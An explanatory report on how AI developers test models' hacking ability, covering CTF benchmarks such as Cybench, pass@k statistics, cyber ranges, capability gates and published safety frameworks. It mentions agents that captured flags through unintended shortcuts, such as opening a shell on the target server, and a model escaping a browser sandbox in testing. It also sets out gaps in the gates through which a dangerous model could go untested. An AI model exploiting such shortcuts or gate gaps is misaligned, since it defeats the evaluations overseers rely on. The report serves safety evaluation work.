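# When benchmark scores should trigger realistic tests of AI hacking ability

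## Hacking benchmarks, cyber ranges and the idea of a capability gate

Developers of large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to break into computer systems. Some of these tests cost much more than others. A developer can run a published set of hacking puzzles automatically for little more than the cost of computing time. Building a simulated company network for the model to attack requires specialists, and testing it on real software requires both specialists and precautions. Some developers therefore use the puzzle results to decide whether to run the more expensive tests. Such a rule is a capability gate, and how well it works depends mainly on what the puzzles measure.

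### What a model does in a capture-the-flag challenge

The puzzles come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, which hackers and students have held since the DEFCON conference of 1993. In the format that AI benchmarks borrow, each challenge hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or cipher, and whoever recovers the flag solves the challenge. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues point out in *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) that a flag makes grading easy, because a program only has to compare two strings.

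*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Stanford University, includes a simple example task called MOTP, short for "multiple one-time password". The model works inside an agent, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and feeds the output back. The computer runs Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. The model starts with a one-line goal (capture the flag on a certain server), the server's address and a list of files. The files contain the source code of a small website whose login page requires a username, a password and several one-time codes. The website runs on a separate server that the agent can reach only over the network. The agent's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to get the real one from the server.

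The model then issues one command at a time, at first mostly to open files. The programmer left a working username and password in the code, and the check on the one-time codes mishandles a certain type of input. A model that reads the code carefully can find both flaws and use them to log in to the live site, which sends back the flag. The model submits the flag, and the grading program compares it with the answer and gives a score of one or zero. None of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 completed this task without help.

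Any route to the string counts as a solution, even one the puzzle's designers never intended. In an early version of Cybench, the target server shared an environment with the agent, and one agent opened a command line on the server instead of solving the puzzle. Another found the flag in cached data left over from the setup. Zhang and colleagues fixed both flaws. They also wrote a solution script for every task, because old CTF puzzles are often impossible to solve when a file is missing or a server is down.

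### Cybench and its relatives

Cybench contains 40 tasks from four competitions for professionals: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. Sixteen of them concern cryptography and eight concern web security. Only two are "pwn" tasks, which involve taking control of a running program or gaining higher privileges on a machine. A Cybench score therefore largely reflects skill at cryptography, which matters to anyone using it to measure the ability to break into networks.

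Zhang and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure has the advantage of being based on what people did, whereas many competitions only have points that the organisers assigned beforehand. But the times are less precise than they look. Some come from automatic announcements on a chat server, and others from the solving times of the eight teams that finished the whole HackTheBox contest. The researchers estimated the 52 minutes for MOTP from an announcement 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, assuming that the task had appeared at the four-hour mark. First solve time still tracked difficulty for the models of 2024 remarkably well, since without help they solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

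Cybench has two modes. In unguided mode the model gets only the task. In guided mode it first answers a series of smaller questions in order, such as which file contains the login details, and the last question asks for the flag. Guided runs produce two more scores, the share of flags captured and the average share of all the small questions answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scored 17.5% unguided, 15.0% on flags with guidance and 43.9% on the small questions. All three are "Cybench scores", so a rule that names Cybench but not the mode is ambiguous.

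Three other public suites are often discussed alongside it. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges, all from one competition that New York University hosts, and ranks their difficulty by the points the organisers assigned. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 critical flaws in real web applications instead of invented puzzles. Instead of finding a flag, the model has to achieve any one of eight attack goals, such as logging in as the administrator. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, and the model has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one.

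Running such a suite is cheap. On Princeton HAL's independent *Cybench* leaderboard, one full run with a model from 2024 or early 2025 cost between $0.48 and $266, depending on the model.

### One attempt or thirty

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Evaluators write pass@1 for the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k for the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and about 79% in thirty.

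| Chance of success per attempt | At least once in 10 attempts | At least once in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate it. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They instead make n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, count the c successes and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n contain no success. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, using the observed rate gives a pass@10 of 40%, while the corrected formula gives 50%, because a random half of the attempts will include the single success half of the time.

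How much repeated attempts raise a suite's score depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. A model with a 5% chance on every one of 40 tasks has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 40%. A model that always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other 38 has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 5%. Real models fall somewhere between. When Zhang and colleagues went from one attempt to the best of three, OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5% on Cybench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%.

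The right k depends partly on the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can try a thousand times without being noticed, so a high k seems fair. On a monitored network, every failed attempt may raise an alarm, so pass@1 is probably more realistic. Cost also matters, since thirty runs of the most expensive model on the Princeton leaderboard would have cost about $8,000.

### From quiz questions to real software

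CTF suites fall in the middle of a range of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, describes most of these tests. The simplest are knowledge benchmarks, which are sets of multiple-choice or open questions about security. They cost almost nothing to run, but they show only what a model can recall, not whether it can act on that knowledge.

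A CTF challenge also requires the model to run tools, read the results and change course when something fails. But it leaves out the scale and mess of real systems. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the tasks are short, involve a few files of tens or hundreds of lines, and contain a weakness that someone planted on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the model knows exactly what it is looking for, which a real intruder often does not, and that published solutions may be in its training data.

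In a cyber range, the target is a simulated network of several machines. The model has to break into one, find out what else is on the network, gain higher privileges and move to other machines, and an early mistake can ruin every later step. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges. Its tests began in 2023 with chat-based questions and became harder over time, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports CTF results and multi-step attacks separately. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute went beyond adapting public CTFs because they lacked realism and complexity and included little that resembled a defender's monitoring. AISI's own ranges mix operating systems, copy the layout of real networks and include defensive tools. Some other ranges lack such tools, and the Frontier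 Model Forum lists the absence of defenders as a common weakness of the method.

Real software adds accidental weaknesses, in programs that nobody simplified for the test. The projects in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which a model must find, trigger and repair a flaw, have a median of 613,227 lines of code. Testers can also vary how much the model knows. In CVE-Bench's "one-day" setting, the model gets the public description of the flaw, as an attacker would just after disclosure, and in the "zero-day" setting it gets only the application and the attack goals. At the far end of the range, the model searches current software for flaws that no one has reported. This search has no answer key, and its results matter outside the test. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 open-source projects, the agents found 25 unknown flaws, which the researchers then had to report to the maintainers.

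This order is a simplification that doesn't always hold. A range has many machines, but its builders chose the weaknesses, while CVE-Bench uses real weaknesses but tests only one application at a time. Realistic tests also aren't always expensive to run or hard to pass. Each CVE-Bench task took between 5 and 24 hours of expert work to build, but anyone can now run the benchmark automatically. The best agents solved 13% of its tasks in 2025, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a reported score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score is for the original version of the benchmark, and its makers have since corrected the scoring. A developer could reasonably use CVE-Bench or CyberGym as the cheap test or as part of the costly one.

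Two methods are not part of the sequence because people take part in them. In red-teaming, security experts probe the model by hand. In a controlled trial, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without the model.

### A gate and the two ways it can fail

A capability gate has three parts: a score, a cut-off and an action that follows when the score reaches the cut-off. For example, a hypothetical gate might require a developer to run a model on the cyber range before release if it solves at least half of Cybench, unguided, within ten attempts per task. The score depends on the mode, the number of attempts allowed per task (k) and elicitation, which is the whole effort to bring out what a model can do, including tools, prompts, computing budget and sometimes extra training. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt would score about 40% with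 ten attempts and miss this cut-off, but would pass with thirty. The gate also means that the developer does not run the range when the score is below the cut-off.

A capability threshold, unlike a gate, is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires it to add protections, such as restrictions on who may use the model. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, includes models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The terms are sometimes used loosely, as when the Frontier Model Forum writes of thresholds that trigger "additional scrutiny and/or safeguards", which covers both ideas. In practice, a developer whose model reaches a gate has to run a test, while reaching a threshold may delay or restrict a product. The Forum considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether a model has reached a threshold.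 A model can pass a gate, do poorly on the range and remain well under the threshold without anything having gone wrong.

A false negative occurs when a model with the dangerous ability scores below the gate. Perhaps the agent allowed it too few steps, or the suite is weighted towards ciphers and the model is best at moving through networks. A false alarm occurs when a model clears the gate without the ability, for example because it saw the solutions in training or found the flag through an unintended shortcut. The developer then uses specialists' time on a range test that shows little. Chance contributes to both errors. If 40 tasks are treated as a random draw from a larger pool, a model that would solve half of the pool will usually score between 35% and 65%, so a model near the cut-off can land on either side of it.

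Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false alarms. At a cut-off of zero, every model takes the realistic test, so the benchmark no longer works as a gate. To reduce both errors at once, a developer needs an easy-to-run test whose scores track the dangerous ability more closely.

A false negative is also harder to discover than a false alarm. The range test itself exposes a false alarm, usually within the same round of testing, but a false negative stays hidden because the developer skipped that test. A developer that reports its gate has never missed a dangerous model therefore has no evidence for the claim unless it also runs the range test on some of the models that scored below the threshold.

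## How developers decide which cyber tests to run

AI developers rarely, if ever, publish a rule that a fixed score on a named hacking benchmark triggers more realistic tests. Microsoft comes closest. It screens its most advanced models with benchmarks and assesses more fully only those that stand out, but the benchmarks measure general skills such as reasoning and programming, not hacking. Amazon runs Cybench before its more realistic tests, but the Cybench score apparently doesn't determine whether it runs them. Meta and Reflection AI, which publish models for anyone to download, mainly compare a new model's hacking ability with that of open models already available. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested the same model on both CTFs and simulated networks.

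### The abilities developers are looking for

Developers run these tests to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so the threshold's wording largely determines what a test must measure. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. It also listed public benchmarks that members had cited in their model reports, though it did not claim the list was complete.

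| Developer | Cyber threshold, in brief | Public benchmarks cited |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and automate attacks on them | Cybench, CyberMetric, CTIBench, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | SWE-bench Verified |
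| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them; scams that cause widespread economic damage | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft ("High") | Meaningful help that lets someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | SecBench |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in operations | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |

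Most of these thresholds combine the concern that a model could let people with little training carry out attacks that now require experts with the concern that it could carry out an attack from start to finish on its own. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major step up. A CTF measures none of these abilities directly, because it has a single planted flaw and no novice for the model to help. Developers that rely on CTFs therefore have to infer those abilities from a simpler one.

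The wording of the thresholds also leaves a lot to judgement. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help is "significant" or how well protected a "hardened" target must be. The thresholds also rarely cover highly skilled, well-funded groups such as state hacking units. These groups could do the most damage, although the Forum suggests they may gain less from the tools at first.

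Three of the six members have cited Cybench. SWE-bench Verified, which also appears three times, tests programming rather than security, using problems from real software projects. Developers use it because a model that can repair unfamiliar code is probably also better at attacking it.

### Microsoft's screening with general benchmarks

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set out a two-stage rule. The first stage was a "leading indicator assessment", a set of benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. Microsoft had to run these benchmarks on any model that it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and on any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure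 of total computation.

The second stage, a "deeper capability assessment", followed for any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities". According to a footnote, a model qualified if it made a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six areas, or if it exceeded the best existing performance in most of them, meaning at least four. Microsoft didn't say how large a jump had to be to count as significant.

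The February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the phrase but drops the footnote, so the published trigger is less exact than it was a year earlier. Microsoft also replaced the 10^26-operation limit for entering the first stage. The stage now covers any model that falls under the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also covers any model that Microsoft has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, as it may be for another company's model, Microsoft uses a third of 10^25 operations.

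Microsoft repeats the first stage during and after initial training, after the later rounds of training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. In 2025 the company promised to repeat the second stage, a deeper assessment, at least every six months too. As of 2026, it promises to do so only when something materially changes the deployed model's risk, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

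Microsoft uses a benchmark in the first stage of its framework only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. This limit is for choosing benchmarks and is not a cut-off for judging models. It excludes benchmarks that have become too easy, so in effect Microsoft must replace its tests as models improve. Each benchmark must also measure an advanced general ability and have enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

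In the second stage, Microsoft tests for the dangerous ability itself. Its staff try to bring out the model's full ability by fine-tuning it, running several copies together or connecting it to suitable tools, with resources comparable to those of the attackers they have in mind. They also consider what the model adds to tools that people can already get, including open models. They rate the risk low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can release models rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards, but models rated high or critical need further review and protections first. The framework doesn't name the cyber tests, so it is unclear whether this stage requires the model to attack a simulated network.

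General benchmarks are attractive as a first stage because one set of results can serve as a warning for biological weapons, hacking and every other risk that Microsoft tracks. The company calls them the most useful early indicator at present. It also says, as it did in 2025, that it intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous abilities, including offensive cyber operations.

But the 2025 definition had a serious gap, because a model that only matched the best existing models would not have triggered the deeper assessment. That may have mattered little when the best models were poor hackers. It matters more now that OpenAI has rated a released model at its highest level of cyber risk, because a second model of equal ability would be just as dangerous. A model with unusual training in security could also have avoided the deeper assessment if its results in mathematics and general reasoning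 were ordinary. The present rule may have the same gaps, depending on how Microsoft now interprets "frontier capabilities".

### Amazon's sequence of tests

Amazon ran simpler cyber tests before realistic ones, as it would have to if benchmark scores decided whether to run the realistic tests. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) started with knowledge tests, then used Cybench, and ended with networks on Hack The Box, an online platform where people practise breaking into computers. They describe the automated tests as gauging the model "before proceeding to" more complex and realistic environments.

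Nova 2.0 Lite answered more than 85% of questions correctly on general knowledge tests such as CyberMetric. It made less progress on Cybench, where it gained 7.5% over the earlier Nova 1.0 Pro in guided mode. If that means percentage points, the gain is three tasks out of 40. Most of the improvement came from tasks rated "easy" or "very easy".

The researchers also read through the model's attempts. In one cryptography task, the programmer had built the RSA encryption key from a single prime number instead of the product of two, which made it insecure. The model spotted the mistake at once and wrote a working script to decrypt the flag. In a task about taking control of a running program, it found the flaw and located the relevant values in memory, but it never produced a working attack. It needed human guidance on a task about intercepted network traffic.

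Krishna and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that Nova's abilities "naturally align" with legitimate security education. That reading is generous, because a model that can find a flaw but can't exploit it lacks a skill that a better agent, more attempts or further training may supply.

The team then moved to Hack The Box, whose networks include Windows, Linux and industrial systems as well as cloud services. It chose private challenges so that the model could not have seen the solutions. In the first of three phases, the model worked alone. In the second, the testers gave it more context about the scenarios where it had failed and tried again. In the third, a person worked with the model to see how useful it was as an assistant. The team also used a separate agent, outside the Hack The Box network, to test whether the model could write malware that evades modern defences.

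According to Krishna and colleagues, Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below Amazon's threshold. They describe only one improvement, in cloud security, and call it marginal ("within 10% of human baseline"). They don't report how many machines or networks the model broke into, so readers can't compare its results with those of other models. Amazon had outside organisations review its findings on weapons and automated AI research, but Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for the cyber tests.

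Amazon does not appear to have used a score to decide whether to test the model on Hack The Box. The researchers state no minimum score, and they went ahead after a modest result on Cybench. Amazon's procedure is therefore a fixed sequence of tests. For a single model, this is safer than requiring a minimum score, because a low Cybench score cannot cancel the realistic test, but the developer has to pay for that test every time.

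### Meta and Reflection: comparison with other open models

Meta instead compared Code World Model, a relatively small model for writing and analysing code, with three open models from 2025. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing it would add little to existing risk. Meta therefore published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and modify the model.

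Meta tested every model on three sets of practical tasks, allowing 15 minutes per attempt and scoring by pass@10. The first set was Cybench in unguided mode. The second was ten Hack The Box machines, for which the agent received detailed information about the weaknesses and a list of steps. When it failed a step, the testers gave it the correct result and let it continue. The third was a private set of 12 tasks in which the model had to exploit flaws in compiled programs, usually to run its own code on a remote system.

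| Model | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Hack The Box machines fully compromised (of 10) | Hack The Box steps completed, on average | Private exploit tasks solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 | 0 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 7 | 0 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 10 | 0 | 53.7% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 11 | 0 | 41.9% | 2 |

On this evidence, Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate". Yet its first cyber threshold is the automated takeover of a well-protected, corporate-scale network, and Meta did not test Code World Model on such a network. Meta acknowledges this and lists what its tests left out, including intrusion detection software, barriers between parts of a network, and defenders who respond to an attack.

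The omission is easier to defend for this model than for a stronger one. A model that can't take over a single machine, even with the weaknesses described and failed steps filled in, seems unlikely to take over a protected company network. Meta relies on that inference but never says how badly a model must do before the network test becomes unnecessary.

The inference depends on how hard the developer tried to get high scores. Meta gave its agents two basic tools for running commands and code, and acknowledges that better tools might have raised the results. It also didn't fine-tune Code World Model for hacking, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is doubtful for an open model, since one capable person could fine-tune it and share the result. Meta calls such fine-tuning valuable and says it plans to include it in future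 tests. In some runs, a model described the steps of an attack without carrying them out, possibly because of its safety training. A user could try to remove that reluctance from a downloaded model.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also assesses a model's risk relative to other models. Beam is the company's first open model and is much larger than Code World Model. Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk "Limited", which it defines as no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders compared with similar open models.

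For the test, Reflection used 50 private CTFs from Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking ability of AI models. Forty, the Atomic Challenges, each test a single skill. The other ten come from CyScenarioBench and require a long series of steps, from exploring the target to acting inside it after the break-in. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge and got no partial credit. Reflection rules out memorised solutions as an explanation for a high score because the challenges are unpublished.

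Irregular labels 14 of the 50 challenges easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. Beam solved nine of the easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It did not solve the expert challenge, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones among the models tested. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50. Most of the CyScenarioBench challenges remained unsolved, and Reflection concludes that the models are reliable on well-defined attacks but fail on longer, more realistic ones.

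Irregular also ran its own evaluation. Beam averaged between 43% and 60% success on individual tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. The two results agree but are not fully independent, because both use Irregular's challenges. Reflection notes that its agent software was not tuned for security work and that better software could raise the scores significantly. It still considers the drop between medium and hard challenges too large for better software to change the rating.

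Such a rating depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. Reflection reports that Beam beats all Western open models at these challenges but falls short of the leading open models overall. Beam therefore looks like an advance in hacking ability when compared only with Western models, but unremarkable when compared with all open models. A downloaded Chinese model is as useful to an attacker as an American one, so the wider group is the reasonable choice. But a comparison with any group shows only that the model isn't much more dangerous than those already available. If the other models have never been tested on a protected corporate network, Meta can't tell from their availability whether they, or its own model, could break into one. Each release also raises the baseline, so a series of models could each add a little risk and still pass.

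Meta and Reflection use such comparisons to support the decision to release a model, but the Forum suggests a more limited use. Developers could select models by the computing power used in training, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant general ability differs materially. The comparison would help them decide which models need attention.

### OpenAI's three tests and its two ratings

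OpenAI reports its tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking both cover professional-level CTFs, CVE-Bench, a cyber range and outside evaluations. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also ran the first three, which are internal tests, on GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI ran the range test on two of these models although it did not rate them "High", so it doesn't seem to reserve the range for models that have already reached the threshold. It runs the tests side by side and combines the results.

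GPT-5.2-Codex shows why the combination matters. OpenAI called it very capable in cybersecurity but placed it below High. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the model found that it did well on individual problems, especially finding and exploiting flaws, but could not carry out full operations with many stages. It failed to put techniques in order and to adapt when something went wrong. Irregular added that the model might do better with other agent software, so this result may not be its limit.

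The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating it applied as a precaution (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman was more direct, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'".

It is less certain whether a model must pass all three tests to earn the High rating. OwnYourAI, an outside website that summarised the card, says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which would explain why its predecessor stayed below High. But requiring all three would fit poorly with OpenAI's definition, which a model can meet by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model that excelled at exploiting flaws but could not navigate a simulated network would meet the definition and still fail the cyber range test. OpenAI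 could avoid this by treating the three results as evidence and leaving the final decision to its experts.

To be rated "Critical", the higher rating, a model must either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

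On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model called Astra. It based the warning on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert judgement. OpenAI acted immediately, before anyone had settled the rating. It tightened the security of its test environments, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began to monitor the model for risky actions during training and evaluation. It also planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

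OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its Astra model's hacking ability with a mixture of public benchmarks, private benchmarks and work by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the solutions in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

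Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that, once someone opened an HTML file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The published examples support the first condition more clearly than the second. They show unknown flaws and working attacks, but only in a browser and an operating system, and the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI may have withheld further evidence because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Either way, the rating depends on experts' judgement of how far a few successes generalise.

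An outside test by Irregular gave slightly different results from OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on single-skill challenges was 100% in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research, but only 52% in evading detection. Irregular warned that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both companies' findings can be true if Irregular's targets had stronger protection than OpenAI's, but this is hard to tell without an agreed standard for "hardened".

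OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra despite the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company strengthened its protections against both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI at first restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The more realistic tests therefore mainly affected who could use which abilities and how closely OpenAI monitors the model.

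### Anthropic's additions and Google DeepMind's alert

Anthropic began with Cybench in February 2025 and added more realistic tests within months. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it worked with the security company Pattern Labs on an evaluation that ranged from separate CTFs to simulations of complex networks. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Opus 4 found flaws more reliably than earlier models, completed multi-step attacks and changed its approach when something didn't work. The model still had trouble keeping to a long plan after an unexpected obstacle. Anthropic mentions no CTF score that Claude had to reach before the network simulations. It has since also cited CyberGym and moved away from Cybench.

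Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below its critical capability level, and Gemini models have reached the alert threshold. An alert means that the model, or the next one, may be close to having the dangerous ability, not that it already has it. This gives the developer time to run more tests and improve safeguards. The approach is closer to a capability gate than Amazon's sequence is, because a result below the critical level has a consequence. The size of the gap between the two thresholds matters because a model can improve after the test through better tools or further training.

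### The scarcity of numerical cut-offs

The table compares the published rules and evaluations in which a sequence of tests or a decision is clear. In the triggers column, "none stated" means the developer doesn't name any further test that a good result would trigger.

| Developer and model | First or main suite | Stated cut-off | What a pass triggers | Tests run | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
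| Microsoft (general rule) | General benchmarks in six areas | No score, only "frontier capabilities" | Deeper capability assessment | Depends on the model | Extra review and safeguards if risk is high or critical |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Knowledge tests and Cybench | None | None stated | Cybench, then Hack The Box networks in three phases | Below threshold, released |
| Meta, Code World Model | Cybench | None, comparison with three open models | None stated | Cybench, Hack The Box machines, private exploit tasks | "Moderate" risk, weights published |
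| Reflection, Beam | 50 private CTFs from Irregular | None, comparison with open models | None stated | The 50 CTFs and Irregular's own evaluation | "Limited" risk, weights published |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | CTFs, CVE-Bench and a cyber range | Thresholds on all three, by an unofficial account | Safeguards for "High" | All three | Treated as "High", released |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Public and private exploit benchmarks | No score, two written conditions | Safeguards for "Critical" | Benchmarks, then expert-led attacks on hardened software | "Critical", released with restrictions |
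| Anthropic, Claude 4 | CTFs | None stated | None stated | CTFs and network simulations | Released |

These documents seldom give a numerical threshold for moving from one test to the next. Microsoft gives figures for the computation that brings a fine-tuned model into its first stage and for the benchmarks it accepts there, but no figure for the performance that leads to the second stage. Amazon, Meta and Reflection publish scores or changes in scores without naming a value that would have changed what they did next. If OpenAI has fixed thresholds on its three tests, they contribute to a risk rating and don't determine whether it runs the cyber range.

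Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because the science of measuring these risks is young and a flexible rule suits different models. The Forum also considers it unclear which combination of results should determine whether a model has reached a threshold. These are fair reasons not to let one score decide a release, but weaker reasons for leaving out a number that would only trigger another test, since a mistake there wastes some specialists' time. Without such a number, a developer can wait until it has seen the scores to decide whether to test further, and nobody outside the company can check whether it followed its own rule.

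## The case for testing in stages

Realistic tests take up specialists' time, which is scarce at AI developers. A model that can't solve isolated puzzles should also fail at attacks that string many such steps together. If both claims are right, developers can require a minimum benchmark score before running realistic tests, which leaves specialists more time for the stronger models.

### Cheap tests and scarce specialists

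The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three levels of testing. At the first level, which takes the least work, a developer compares the new model's benchmark results with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer looks for "bottleneck" abilities, meaning skills that would-be attackers lack and the model might supply. If the model has those, the developer can simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. Models well behind the frontier usually need only the first level. The Forum presents this order as a guide, and notes that developers often run the levels in parallel or move back and forth between them.

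The levels differ greatly in how much time and work they require. A comparison with earlier models takes days because it relies mostly on automated benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks because people have to run some of the tests by hand and review the findings, and it takes longer if the early results raise questions. The Forum gives no duration for full simulations but calls them "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that every model needs one. That description fits trials with human participants better than cyber ranges, which developers can reuse, although someone still has to maintain the range and interpret what the model did there.

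OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for "scalable" automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent model releases. The company attributes the faster pace to advances in reasoning, which let it improve its models with less new training than before. It still plans occasional "deep dives" led by experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

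A test that needs few resources also lets a developer measure the same model repeatedly during training and notice a sudden jump in ability. Even public suites can be too slow for this. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, describes running all 1,507 CyberGym tasks at every step of development as resource-intensive. Its developers picked 200 representative tasks for routine use, which reduced the work by 86.7%. The Forum describes a similar shortcut that uses part of a benchmark as a small capability gate. The developer runs that part first, and runs the rest only if the model comes close to a worrying level.

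Public suites also let people compare models from different companies. Krishna and colleagues give this as a reason for using Cybench at Amazon, where they wanted "standardized, reproducible metrics". Anyone can download Cybench's 40 tasks and check a published score, which few people can do for a result from a company's private network simulation.

CTFs' advantage in comparability may be shrinking. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also criticizes the lack of open, reproducible ranges with several machines, but it publishes a collection of its own. The collection has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, as well as 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The paper tests six AI systems on it with the same prompts and budgets, and concludes that testing on such ranges is necessary. If other evaluators adopt the collection, comparability will no longer be a strong reason to prefer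 CTFs.

Benchmark scores are also less comparable than they look. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers equip their agents with different tools and prompts, which makes it hard to compare results between companies. *Feyospace-v1*, for example, uses figures for closed models that come from the companies that made them, while the open models all ran in the same setup. A few points' difference between two companies' models may therefore come from the agent software. This hardly matters for a company's internal gate, because the company can test all its own models in the same way. A gate for the whole industry would have to standardize the testing setup as well as the cut-off.

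### The claim that CTF success is necessary

The low price of CTF tests doesn't justify using them as a gate unless their scores are also evidence about the danger. The case for a gate therefore assumes that any model able to carry out a real attack can also solve CTF challenges. If so, a model that can't solve them can't carry out the attack. Solving them isn't sufficient, though, because a model that solves them all may still fail on a real network.

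In its report on Beam, Reflection AI calls strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that a model would help real attackers. It says this evidence is not sufficient because its puzzles leave out tasks such as keeping a foothold on a machine after breaking in, or attacking well-protected targets, but it doesn't argue that the evidence is necessary.

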